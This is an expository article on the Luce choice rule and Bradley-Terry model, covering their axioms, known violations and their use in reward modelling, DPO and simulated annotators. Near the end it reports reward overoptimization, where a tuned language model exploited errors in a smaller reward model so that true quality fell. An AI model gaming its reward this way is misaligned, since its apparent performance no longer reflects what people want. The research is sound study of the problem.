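# The Luce Choice Rule as a Model of Human Pairwise Preference, and Its Limits When Preferences Have Several Modes

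## The choice rule and its place in training AI on human comparisons

The Luce choice rule models how people choose between two options. Each option has a positive weight for the person choosing, and the probability that the person picks it is its weight divided by the sum of the two weights. The rule comes from twentieth-century psychology and statistics, where researchers applied it to problems such as taste tests. AI developers now use the same formula, called the Bradley-Terry model, to turn people's judgements about chatbot answers into a training signal.

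Each training example comes from a comparison in which an annotator, often a paid contractor, reads a prompt and two responses and picks the response he or she prefers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a review of the field for statisticians, gives an example from the PRISM dataset in which someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One language model answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, and the dataset stores that choice as a label alongside the prompt and both responses. The label doesn't show how much better the second answer seemed, or whether the annotator cared about the name, the extra length or the cautious tone.

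Researchers used pairwise human comparisons to train AI before they applied the method to chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had contractors compare pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The contractors typically took three to five seconds per pair. They could also call a pair a tie, which the researchers recorded as half a pick for each clip, or say that they could not compare the two, in which case the researchers discarded the pair.

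### The formula in weights and in scores

Write w(A) and w(B) for the weights that two options carry for one person. The probability that this person picks A over B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{w(A)}{w(A) + w(B)}$$

If A has weight 3 and B has weight 1, the person picks A 75% of the time. Weights of 30 and 10 give 75% as well, because only the ratio matters.

Most work in AI uses the logarithm of the weight, which is called the score: s = log w. The formula then becomes

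$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(s(A) - s(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In the example the scores are log 3 ≈ 1.10 and log 1 = 0, and σ(1.10) is 75% again. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of about 2.20 gives 90% and a gap of about 4.60 gives 99%. No finite gap gives certainty.

Multiplying every weight by ten adds the same constant to every score. This leaves the predictions unchanged, because they depend only on the gap between two scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes this point about the networks that AI developers train. Developers often fix the average score at zero for convenience.

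Christiano and colleagues modified the formula by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one clip is obviously better. This caps the predicted probability of any pick at 95%.

### Where it came from

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that a person who judges the same pair repeatedly doesn't always give the same answer. He supposed that the impression each item makes varies around a typical value, following a bell curve, and that the person reports whichever impression is stronger at the time. At the end of the 1920s, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo wrote down the formula in terms of weights while working on chess ratings. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952, and the model was named after them. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982)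 traces his interest to sensory testing, where judges tire quickly and find it easier to compare two samples than to grade many.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 from an axiom about choices out of larger sets. His version amounts to replacing Thurstone's bell curve for the difference between two impressions with a logistic curve, which has a similar shape, so the two models differ very little in practice. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) cites a table Luce published in which they gave nearly identical predictions for pairs. Many more derivations have followed, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects some two dozen.

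The Luce choice rule is a claim about behaviour, that a person's picks follow the ratio of the options' weights. The Bradley-Terry model is the same formula used as a statistical tool, which an analyst fits to comparison data to estimate scores. An analyst can fit the model to data from people who don't follow the rule, and the software will still return a score for every option.

### From labels to a reward model

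A language model can produce endlessly many different responses, so developers can't keep a rating for each one the way a chess federation does for each player. To score responses that no annotator has seen, they train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns one score. They usually start with a language model already trained on a large body of text and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number.

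Training then adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual picks as probable as possible. For a prompt x with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

where r is the reward model's score and 𝔼 is the average over all labels. The quantity inside the logarithm is the Bradley-Terry probability of the pick that the annotator made. If the preferred response is ahead by 1.10, that probability is 75% and the label costs 0.29. If the preferred response is behind by 1.10, the probability is 25% and the label costs 1.39. Each training step also pushes the two scores apart in proportion to the probability that the network gave to the wrong answer, so the second label pushes three times as hard as the first.

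Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two responses, and 75 pick A while 25 pick B. If the two scores are equal, the average loss is 0.69. If A's score is 2.20 higher, the loss is only slightly lower, at 0.65, because the 25 labels for B add much more to it. The loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the gap is 1.10, where the predicted probability of choosing A matches the 75% in the data. The gap that minimises the loss therefore depends on how often labels disagree. It is zero when they are evenly split and grows without limit as they approach unanimity. In practice a pair may get a single label, and the network has to generalise from similar pairs.

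The loss does not depend on why the labels disagree. One annotator who picks A three times out of four produces the same 75/25 split as a group in which three quarters always pick A and one quarter always pick B.

### From scores to a tuned language model

The developer next tunes the language model towards responses with high scores, usually by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries things out and adjusts towards whatever earns reward. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. High scores are only part of the objective:

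$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here π is the model in training, and the average is over the responses it generates. π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much π's probabilities differ from π_ref's, and is zero when they match. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

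*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. First, it keeps the language model close to the kinds of responses the reward model was trained on, because the reward model is accurate only for those and can give unreliable high scores to others. Second, it preserves some variety, because a language model trained only to maximize reward would tend to settle on a single high-scoring answer.

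This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

The best model multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows with the response's score. If the reference model produces two responses equally often and their scores differ by 1.10, the tuned model produces them in a ratio of 3 to 1 at β = 1, the same ratio as their weights. At β = 0.5 the ratio is 9 to 1, and at β = 0.1 it is about 59,000 to 1. So a low β, which is set independently of the annotators, can turn a mild preference in the labels into a near-certainty in the model's output.

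Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, merges the two steps. They ran the solution backwards. If the best model follows from the scores, then the scores must also follow from the best model:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is very hard to compute, since it involves a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and it disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the remaining part into the reward-model loss gives

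$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The developer can minimise this loss directly on the labels, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. A response's score is now β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the reference model. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did as well as or better than the older procedure at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a short dialogue. DPO still applies a sigmoid to the difference between two scores, so it still assumes the Bradley-Terry model of the annotator.

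### How standard the model still is

The Luce choice rule, called the Bradley-Terry model when there are two options, remains the default model of human comparisons in AI training in 2026. Liu and colleagues describe reward modelling followed by tuning as the standard framework, present Bradley-Terry as a widely used model for the labels, and derive DPO from it. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a second use, in public leaderboards, where people compare answers from two language models and analysts fit Bradley-Terry scores to the models themselves. Some alternative methods work directly with preference probabilities instead of a single score. For some tasks, developers don't need human comparisons because a program can check the answer.

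Liu and colleagues also point out that the standard setup assumes every annotator shares one underlying preference mechanism. Real datasets pool labels from many people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that fitting one score to the pooled labels produces a summary that depends on who gave the labels and how the developer combined them, rather than a neutral "human preference".

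Thurstone had already seen the difficulty. He derived his law for a single observer and thought it safe to extend to a group only "if the group is not split in some curious way". Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper contains an example of such a split. Two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three different diets, and each judge compared every pair of diets five times. The first judge picked diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons, while the second picked it in seven of ten. When the judges' results are pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, which suggests that the roasts were about equally good. Bradley reported a large effect of diet in these data and attributed it to the judges' disagreement. The pooled results account for only 1.07 of the total test statistic of 9.58.

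### Favourite temperatures

Pork from three diets gives only three options to compare. When the options vary continuously, we can study the shape of a preference as well as its direction. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of coffee served at different temperatures.

Suppose the options are cups of coffee at every temperature from iced to scalding, and one person has a weight for each. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the choice probabilities, so the weights can be scaled to add up to one across the whole range. They then form a probability distribution, which Dumoulin and colleagues call the person's implicit preference distribution. Its density (the height of the curve) at each temperature is that option's weight in the choice rule. The distribution is implicit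 because the person reveals it only through choices and may not be able to state it.

A mode is a peak of this curve. Someone who likes coffee best at 65 °C and less the further it is from that temperature has one mode. Someone who likes both iced and hot coffee but dislikes it lukewarm has two, with a valley between them. If the curve is equally high at both peaks and one-thirtieth as high in the valley, then under the Luce choice rule this person chooses iced over lukewarm about 97% of the time, hot over lukewarm just as often, and iced over hot half the time.

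If half the people in a crowd have a single preference peak at iced and the other half have a single peak at hot, the average of their curves can be exactly the two-peaked curve of the person who likes both. However, a developer collects individual labels, and each label comes from somebody with one peak. This raises the question of whether a population with two favourite temperatures behaves like one person with two.

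## What the rule assumes about the person choosing

Luce derived his choice rule from two conditions on a single person's choices. He proved that anyone who meets both conditions chooses as if every option carried a weight.

### Positivity and the choice axiom

Both conditions concern someone who picks one option from a menu of two or more. Positivity means that, between any two options, the person sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. People do vary in this way. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) cites an experiment in which 11 of 12 subjects chose differently when given the same set of options again. But positivity must hold for every pair, and it is much less plausible when one option is plainly worse.

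Under the choice axiom, the odds of picking one option over another do not depend on what else is on the menu. Suppose someone picks coffee over tea three times out of four, so the odds are 3 to 1. If the café adds milk, the person will sometimes pick milk, but must still pick coffee three times as often as tea. They might pick coffee half the time, milk a third of the time and tea a sixth of the time. Economists often call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

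Luce stated the axiom in terms of a shortlist, such as coffee and tea. The probability of picking coffee from the full menu must equal the probability of picking either coffee or tea from that menu, times the probability of picking coffee when only those two are available. In the example, that is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) note in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* that the two versions of the axiom are equivalent.

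The weights follow in a few steps. Take any option r as a reference and give it weight 1. Let the weight of every other option be its odds against r in a straight choice:

$$w(A) = \frac{P(A \succ r)}{P(r \succ A)}$$

Positivity ensures that this number is finite and above zero. Now let the person choose from A, B and r together. By the choice axiom, the odds of A against r are still w(A) and the odds of B against r are still w(B), so the odds of A against B are w(A)/w(B). By the axiom again, these odds hold on every other menu that contains A and B. The probabilities on any menu M are therefore proportional to the weights, and since they add up to one,

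$$P(A \text{ from } M) = \frac{w(A)}{\sum_{B \in M} w(B)}$$

With two options, this is the formula from the previous section. The converse also holds, because positive weights give every option some chance of being chosen, and the ratio of the probabilities of A and B is w(A)/w(B) on any menu that contains both.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues worked out what the choice axiom implies without positivity. A person who meets only the axiom behaves as if choosing in two steps, first discarding everything except the options that tie for best under a fixed ranking, and then picking among those by weight. Such a person can reject an option every time, which positive weights do not allow.

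### Odds multiply

The odds of A against B are w(A)/w(B), so for any third option C

$$\frac{w(A)}{w(C)} = \frac{w(A)}{w(B)} \times \frac{w(B)}{w(C)}$$

If a person picks A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in both cases. Under the rule, the odds of A over C must then be 9 to 1, so the person picks A over C 90% of the time. The score gaps between A and B and between B and C are each 1.10, and they add up to a gap of 2.20 between A and C.

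Other models of choice also determine the third probability from the first two, but give slightly different values. By Yellott's formulas, Thurstone's model, which uses a bell curve, gives 91%. A model proposed by the biologist Richard Dawkins in 1969, in which a fluctuating level of excitation must pass each option's threshold, gives 87.5%. Yellott notes that all three models fit Dawkins's large set of pairwise data very well. A good fit to pairwise choices is therefore weak evidence for the Luce choice rule over similar models.

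Because odds multiply, a person who follows the rule can't have cyclic preferences. If they pick A over B and B over C more than half the time, A has a larger weight than B, and B a larger weight than C, so they must also pick A over C more than half the time. *Pairwise Choice Markov Chains* (Ragain and Ugander, 2016) points out that they must pick A over C at least as often as they pick A over B or B over C, whichever is more frequent.

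The same person can still go round in a circle by chance. In the example, the probability of picking A over B, then B over C, then C over A is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10, or 5.6%. The opposite circle has probability 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.90, which is also 5.6%. Under the rule the two directions always balance:

$$P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ C)\,P(C \succ A) = P(B \succ A)\,P(C \succ B)\,P(A \succ C)$$

This is Luce's product rule, another way of writing that odds multiply.

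Under the rule, an even split between two options always means that their weights are equal, so they must do equally well against every third option. Someone who picks at random because a poem and a proof are too different to compare also produces an even split, and an analyst who applies the rule will conclude that this person values them equally.

### What pairwise data can test

The choice axiom relates choices from a menu to choices from smaller menus, so data on pairs can't test it. The only menus smaller than a pair contain a single option, which the person is certain to pick. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, therefore call the axiom vacuous for pairs. Pairs can test the product rule, but only if the comparisons form a closed loop. If a person compares A with B and B with C but never A with C, any percentages strictly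 between 0% and 100% will fit some set of weights.

Alós-Ferrer and Mihm extended the product rule to menus of any size. The product of the choice probabilities around any loop must be the same in both directions. Suppose we know how often a person picks each of a, b and c over d, and how often they pick each when choosing among a, b and c. These data contain no loop of pairs, and no menu contains another, but they can still contradict the rule. If a does better than b against d, it must also do better than b in the three-way choice.

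Preference data for AI may have no loops. If a developer collects two responses to each prompt and asks for one comparison of each pair, each response is compared with only one other. Taken pair by pair, such data can't contradict the rule, whatever the annotators choose. A conflict can appear only when the reward model has to give similar responses similar scores, and then either the network or the rule could be the cause. A proper test needs at least three responses to the same prompt and many comparisons of each pair.

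### The rule as noise added to scores

The same formula follows from Thurstone's picture of varying impressions. Let each impression be the option's score plus some random noise, so that the person takes the option with the larger sum. The Luce choice rule results if the noise is independent from one option to the next and follows the Gumbel distribution (also called the double exponential), for which

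$$P(\varepsilon \le x) = \exp\!\big(-e^{-x}\big)$$

The Gumbel distribution has a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Statisticians use it to model the largest of many independent values.

Yellott credits the result to Holman and Marley and gives a short proof. Gumbel noise can be written as ε = −log T, where T is the wait for a random event that happens once per unit of time on average. Since the score is log w, the score plus the noise is log(w/T). The person therefore picks A when w(A)/T_A is larger than w(B)/T_B, which is the same as T_A/w(A) being smaller than T_B/w(B).

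Dividing a waiting time by w makes the event w times as frequent. The choice is then like a race between two alarms that go off at random, one at an average rate of w(A) and the other at w(B), where the person picks whichever rings first. The probability that A's alarm wins is

$$\int_0^\infty w(A)\,e^{-w(A)t}\; e^{-w(B)t}\,dt = \frac{w(A)}{w(A)+w(B)}$$

The first part of the integral is the chance that A's alarm rings at time t, and the last factor is the chance that B's has not rung by then. Each additional option adds another factor like the last one, and the same calculation then gives the general formula.

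Yellott examined in 1977 which kinds of noise produce the Luce rule. For choices between two options, Gumbel noise and some other kinds do, because the rule requires only that the difference between the two noise terms follow a logistic curve. Yellott thought the other kinds technically acceptable but unappealing. Once the person also chooses among three options, only Gumbel noise works, provided the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. Yellott guessed that three-way choices would also identify the noise distribution when it isn't Gumbel, but gave a counterexample in a later note, which doesn't affect the Gumbel result.

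He also derived Gumbel noise from a principle weaker than the choice axiom. Suppose a person may take one drink from a tray with a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. On another day the tray holds ten identical copies of each drink. It seems reasonable that the person should be equally likely to take coffee on both days. Among models with independent noise, only Gumbel noise guarantees this for every number of copies.

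### The red bus and the blue bus

The best-known objection to the choice axiom comes from copying just one option, whereas Yellott's principle copies every option equally often. The economist Gérard Debreu raised the objection in 1960 in a review of Luce's work, and it is now usually explained with buses. A commuter takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour, which the commuter doesn't care about. Under the rule the three options have equal weights, so each gets one third of the trips. But the new bus gives the commuter no reason to take the train less often, so we would expect them to take the train half the time and each bus a quarter of the time.

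Gul and colleagues describe a starker case, in which someone chooses a bus over the train 60% of the time, whatever the bus's colour. If the choice is between the train and buses in three colours, the train could well keep its 40% while each bus gets 20%. The rule gives each bus a weight of 3 and the train a weight of 2, so the train's share falls to 2/11, or 18%.

An experimenter who offered the first commuter only pairs would see no violation of the rule, since every pair splits evenly, as three equal weights predict. Debreu's original example, which Ragain and Ugander recount, violates the rule using only pairs. It involves two recordings of Beethoven's eighth symphony under different conductors and one recording of a Debussy quartet. A listener might pick each Beethoven recording over the Debussy half the time, yet pick one Beethoven over the other 90% of the time, because only the conductor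 differs. The rule doesn't allow this, because two even splits against the Debussy make all three weights equal, so the two Beethovens must also split evenly.

Two recordings of the same symphony share most of what makes an impression on the listener, so most of the noise is common to both and cancels out when they are compared. This violates the assumption that the noise is independent. Small differences are therefore easier to notice between similar options than between dissimilar ones. The same could easily happen with chatbot responses. If two answers are identical except for one wrong date, an annotator may pick the correct one almost every time, yet choose each of them about equally often over a third answer in a different style.

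The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a model in 1972 that handles both of Debreu's cases. In elimination by aspects, a person picks some feature that matters, discards every option without it, and repeats this with further features until one option is left. *Elimination by aspects*, an entry in an online guide to behavioural economics, gives the example of a traveller who first drops all hotels with fewer than three stars and then those far from the beach. In Tversky's version the person draws each feature at random, with a probability proportional to its weight. For two options, features that both share make no difference:

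$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\text{weight of features only A has}}{\text{weight of features only A has} + \text{weight of features only B has}}$$

Suppose the Beethoven symphony has weight 8.5, the better conductor 0.9, the other conductor 0.1 and the Debussy recording 9. The listener then picks the better conductor 90% of the time when both recordings are of the Beethoven. Against the Debussy, the listener picks the Beethoven 51% of the time with the better conductor and 49% with the other. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) showed that elimination by aspects follows from adding Gumbel-type noise to the separate features, and that the Luce choice rule is a special case.

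In a related model by Gul and colleagues, the person first picks an attribute, such as "bus" or "train", according to its weight, and then picks an option that has it. They stress that the attributes depend on the chooser, so a red bus and a blue bus aren't duplicates for someone who cares about colour.

Duplicates are a bigger problem where options form a continuum. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) studies robots that learn from people's choices among possible movements, where almost every movement has countless near-copies. Its model divides each option's weight by a measure of how many similar options are available. This halves the weight of each bus and restores the expected probabilities of one half, one quarter and one quarter. In a choice between two options, however, similarity is symmetric, so the division shrinks both weights by the same factor and leaves the prediction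 unchanged.

### Tversky's cycles

Elimination by aspects still doesn't allow cycles. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, had tried to produce them in individual people. He used five gambles, a to e. Gamble a gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each further gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so gamble e gave an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw the chance as the black part of a disc rather than a number, so small differences were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore these differences between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to notice the difference between a and e and choose the better chance.

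He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and invited back the eight whose first answers leaned this way. Each of them then chose between the gambles in every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. The table shows one participant's choices between gamble a and the others. The last column is calculated by multiplying that participant's own odds between neighbouring gambles, as the Luce choice rule requires.

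| Choice | Picked a | Expected from multiplying odds |
|---|---|---|
| a or b | 75% | 75% |
| a or c | 70% | 94.4% |
| a or d | 45% | 98.6% |
| a or e | 15% | 99.7% |

This person picked each gamble over the next one at least 75% of the time, but picked the last over the first 85% of the time. No set of weights predicts choice rates close to these. Another participant described the method in an interview as taking the higher prize when the gambles were close together and the higher probability when they were far apart. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their preferences had been transitive.

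Six of the eight people showed a cycle of this kind, and the cycle was statistically significant for five of them by Tversky's test. He had chosen both the people and the gambles to produce cycles, so the experiment shows that cycles can occur but doesn't measure how common they are. When he gave 36 other students a single session, 13 met his screening criterion with these gambles, but only 6 did with gambles whose chances were further apart.

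Psychologists have argued about these data ever since. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) report in *Violations of transitive preference* that in 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found an error in Tversky's statistical test. With a corrected test, only one of the eight participants departed significantly from transitivity, though more accurate recent methods find three. Birnbaum (2010) ran new tests with other gambles and found few people whose choices fit the type of rule Tversky proposed. Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data along with four replications and reached a conclusion closer to Tversky's. A model that predicts cycles fit well and fit best for two thirds of the participants for whom their models made predictions.

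Another explanation, from Regenwetter and his co-authors, is that people's preferences change from one occasion to the next but are transitive on each. Suppose someone ranks three options A > B > C on a third of occasions, B > C > A on another third, and C > A > B on the rest. Each ranking is transitive, but over many occasions the person picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

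This explanation does little to support the Luce choice rule. The rule requires the product of the probabilities around the loop to be the same in both directions, but for the person with three rankings it is 8/27 in one direction and 1/27 in the other. For people like the participant in the table, multiplying the odds for two of the pairs doesn't give the odds for the third, whichever side is right about transitivity.

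### Luce's assessment after twenty years

Evidence against the rule also comes from outside the study of gambles. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (2006) reviews several decades of experiments on how and when people violate principles of consistent choice. In *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model* (1978), two undergraduates sorted eight sounds into eight categories of loudness. Their answers departed significantly from Luce's model, especially when payoffs favoured some answers over others, but not from a version of Thurstone's. This experiment is only indirect evidence about preference labels, because sorting sounds is a different task from picking from a pair.

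Ragain and Ugander used two datasets on how people in San Francisco travelled to work and to the shops. Both datasets violate the choice axiom, and a model that does not assume the axiom predicted the choices significantly better than a model with one weight per option. The data pool many travellers, so some of the violations may come from differences between people rather than from each person's own choices.

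Luce discussed a number of the studies that contradicted his axiom in 1977, and he acknowledged that it doesn't hold for real choices in general. He thought its greatest strength was perhaps as a "canon of probabilistic rationality", a standard for how a consistent person would choose. The theorem of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues supports this view by showing that the axiom is a probabilistic version of a standard condition on rational choice, under which someone who picks apple pie from a long menu will still pick it after the café takes other desserts off. But a reward model learns from what annotators actually pick, and they may not choose as consistently as the axiom requires.

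### What annotation adds

Luce's conditions describe one person. A developer who fits a single Bradley-Terry model to labels from many annotators makes four further assumptions:

- Annotators never find two responses equally good.
- Each label is independent of the others.
- All annotators have the same level of noise.
- All annotators have the same weights.

The formula leaves no room for ties because the two probabilities add up to one. Unless the developer lets annotators declare a tie, as Christiano and colleagues did, an annotator who values two answers equally must still choose one. Most theories of choice assume that people effectively choose at random in this situation. Slovic pointed out that they might instead follow a fixed rule. If an annotator always picks the longer of two equally good answers, the labels will consistently favor length, and the reward model will learn a large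 gap between answers that the annotator valued equally.

The training loss adds up the labels as if each were an independent draw, but a person who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it. Tversky mixed irrelevant gambles into his sessions to prevent this. Labels from one annotator also reflect that annotator's tastes, so a developer learns less about a population from 100 labels by one person than from one label by each of 100 people.

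The noise level determines how reliably a person picks the option with the higher score. We can add it to the formula as a number λ:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{s(A) - s(B)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Combining labels from several annotators can break the rule even when each annotator follows it exactly. Suppose two annotators agree that A scores 1.10 above B, and B 1.10 above C. One is careful, with λ = 0.5, and picks A over B 90% of the time. The other is in a hurry, with λ = 2, and picks A only 63% of the time. Their pooled labels favour A over B 77% of the time, and B over C just as often. Under the rule, the odds multiply, so A should beat C 92% of the time, but the pooled figure is 87%. The noise can also differ between prompts. If annotators have to guess which of two long proofs is correct, the scores will end up close together even if one proof is sound and the other worthless.

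The assumption that all annotators share the same weights is the strongest, because it rules out differences in taste. Suppose one annotator gives two responses weights of 9 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 9. If each labels the pair equally often, the labels will split evenly, and the reward model will give both responses the same score, although each annotator prefers one of them nine times out of ten. The shared-weights assumption also presupposes that each annotator had a preference before seeing the pair, but people may form one on the spot.

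## Generating preference labels with the rule and recovering the distribution behind them

Researchers often use the Luce choice rule to generate comparison data without human annotators. They specify a simulated annotator's preferences, and a program applies the rule to make that annotator's choices. Because the researchers know the preferences behind the labels, they can check how much of those preferences a trained model recovers.

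### Drawing a label

The procedure takes four steps:

1. Choose a weight for every option. The weights can come from an implicit preference distribution p*, or from a scoring model, in which case each weight is the exponential of the score.
2. Draw two options, A and B.
3. Compute the probability that the annotator picks A, which is p*(A) / (p*(A) + p*(B)).
4. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below that probability, record A as the winner. Otherwise record B.

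Suppose a simulated coffee drinker gives hot coffee a weight of 6, iced coffee 4 and lukewarm coffee 0.2. The probability of picking hot over iced is 60%, so a random number of 0.37 produces the label "hot" and 0.81 produces "iced". Against lukewarm coffee, hot wins 97% of the time and iced 95%.

The second step doesn't affect the choice probabilities, but it determines which of them can be estimated from the labels. One common practice, mentioned by Dumoulin and colleagues, is to draw both options independently from the language model as it was before preference training. If a program never draws lukewarm cups, its labels contain no information about the dip in preference between the two favourite temperatures.

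### Sampled labels, fixed labels and the temperature

A simpler program skips the random number and always records the option with the higher weight as the winner. Hot coffee then wins all 100 comparisons against iced, and all 100 against lukewarm. The labels preserve the drinker's ranking but lose the sizes of the gaps between options. A reward model can learn from sampled labels that hot coffee's score is 0.41 above iced and 3.40 above lukewarm. With these deterministic labels, the loss keeps falling as both gaps grow, so their final sizes depend on the network and on when training stops.

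The noise level λ, or temperature, connects the two kinds of label. Dividing scores by λ is the same as raising weights to the power 1/λ:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{w(A)^{1/\lambda}}{w(A)^{1/\lambda}+w(B)^{1/\lambda}}$$

The drinker picks hot over iced 55% of the time at λ = 2, 60% at λ = 1, 69% at λ = 0.5 and 98% at λ = 0.1. The share of labels favoring hot approaches 100% as λ approaches zero and 50% as λ grows.

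The share of labels that favour the better response depends on the temperature and on how far apart the scores are. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) calculated this share for a language model whose responses to one prompt have normally distributed scores. With a standard deviation of 1, their formula gives 63% correct labels at λ = 2, 73% at λ = 1 and 83% at λ = 0.5. Doubling the spread of the scores has the same effect as halving the temperature. This is one reason they suggest comparing responses to different prompts, whose scores tend to be further apart.

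Sun and colleagues also interpret the random number in step four in an unusual way, as the developer's random choice of annotator. In their account, the labels vary only because of this choice. Each annotator always gives the same answer to a given pair, based on a score common to everyone plus that annotator's personal bias for each response. If the biases behave like independent Gumbel noise, the labels obey the Luce choice rule exactly, so the rule can accommodate some disagreement between people. But someone who likes one iced coffee usually likes other cold cups too, so the biases for those cups are correlated, which violates the independence assumption.

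### Simulated robot teachers

Simulated annotators are cheap, answer instantly and have known preferences. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses them in a benchmark for training simulated robots from comparisons of short clips. The benchmark has two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, each with its own reward function that scores every clip.

Earlier researchers had mostly tested such methods with an annotator who always picks the clip with the higher score. Lee and colleagues considered this unrealistic and wrote a program that can imitate several human failings. It first discards the pair if both clips score below a threshold. If the scores are nearly equal, it declares a tie. Otherwise it draws a label from the Luce choice rule, and finally it reverses that label with some fixed probability. The program can also give more weight to the end of a clip, as a forgetful viewer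 might. The benchmark turns these features on one at a time:

| Simulated teacher | How it labels |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the higher score |
| Stoc | Draws labels from the rule at λ = 1 |
| Mistake | Picks the higher score, then reverses 10% of labels at random |
| Skip | Discards pairs in which both clips score low |
| Equal | Declares a tie when scores are close |
| Myopic | Picks the higher score after giving later moments more weight |

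Lee and colleagues tested two leading algorithms that both fit a Bradley-Terry reward model. Both did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did poorly with Stoc and Mistake. On one of the harder tasks, teaching a four-legged robot to walk, ties and skipped pairs worked better than perfect labels.

Stoc gave poor results even though this teacher follows the rule that the reward model assumes. However, its labels are noisier, and the algorithms had a limited number of them. The Mistake teacher breaks the rule because it errs equally often on close and easy pairs. It picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, so the rule requires it to pick A over C 98.8% of the time, but it does so only 90% of the time. Christiano and colleagues' correction for random answers handles errors of this kind if the developer knows how frequent they are.

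Researchers still use these teachers. For example, *RIME* (2024), which describes a method for learning from noisy preferences, takes its Oracle, Equal and Mistake teachers from the benchmark.

### "Gold" reward models

Language models have no built-in reward function, so researchers use a large reward model in place of human judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then tuned a language model to score highly on a small model and scored its responses with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, because the language model had begun to exploit errors in the small model. Measuring this with human judges would have taken a very large number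 of comparisons.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is made much larger than the models that learn from it in order to imitate the complexity of human preferences, which a network of limited size cannot fully capture.

Gao and colleagues used fixed labels after trying sampled ones and finding the results noisier. Fixed labels leave out how confident the gold model is, so the small models' scores came out on the wrong scale. The researchers corrected this afterwards by rescaling each model's scores to fit the gold model's probabilities on a separate set of pairs.

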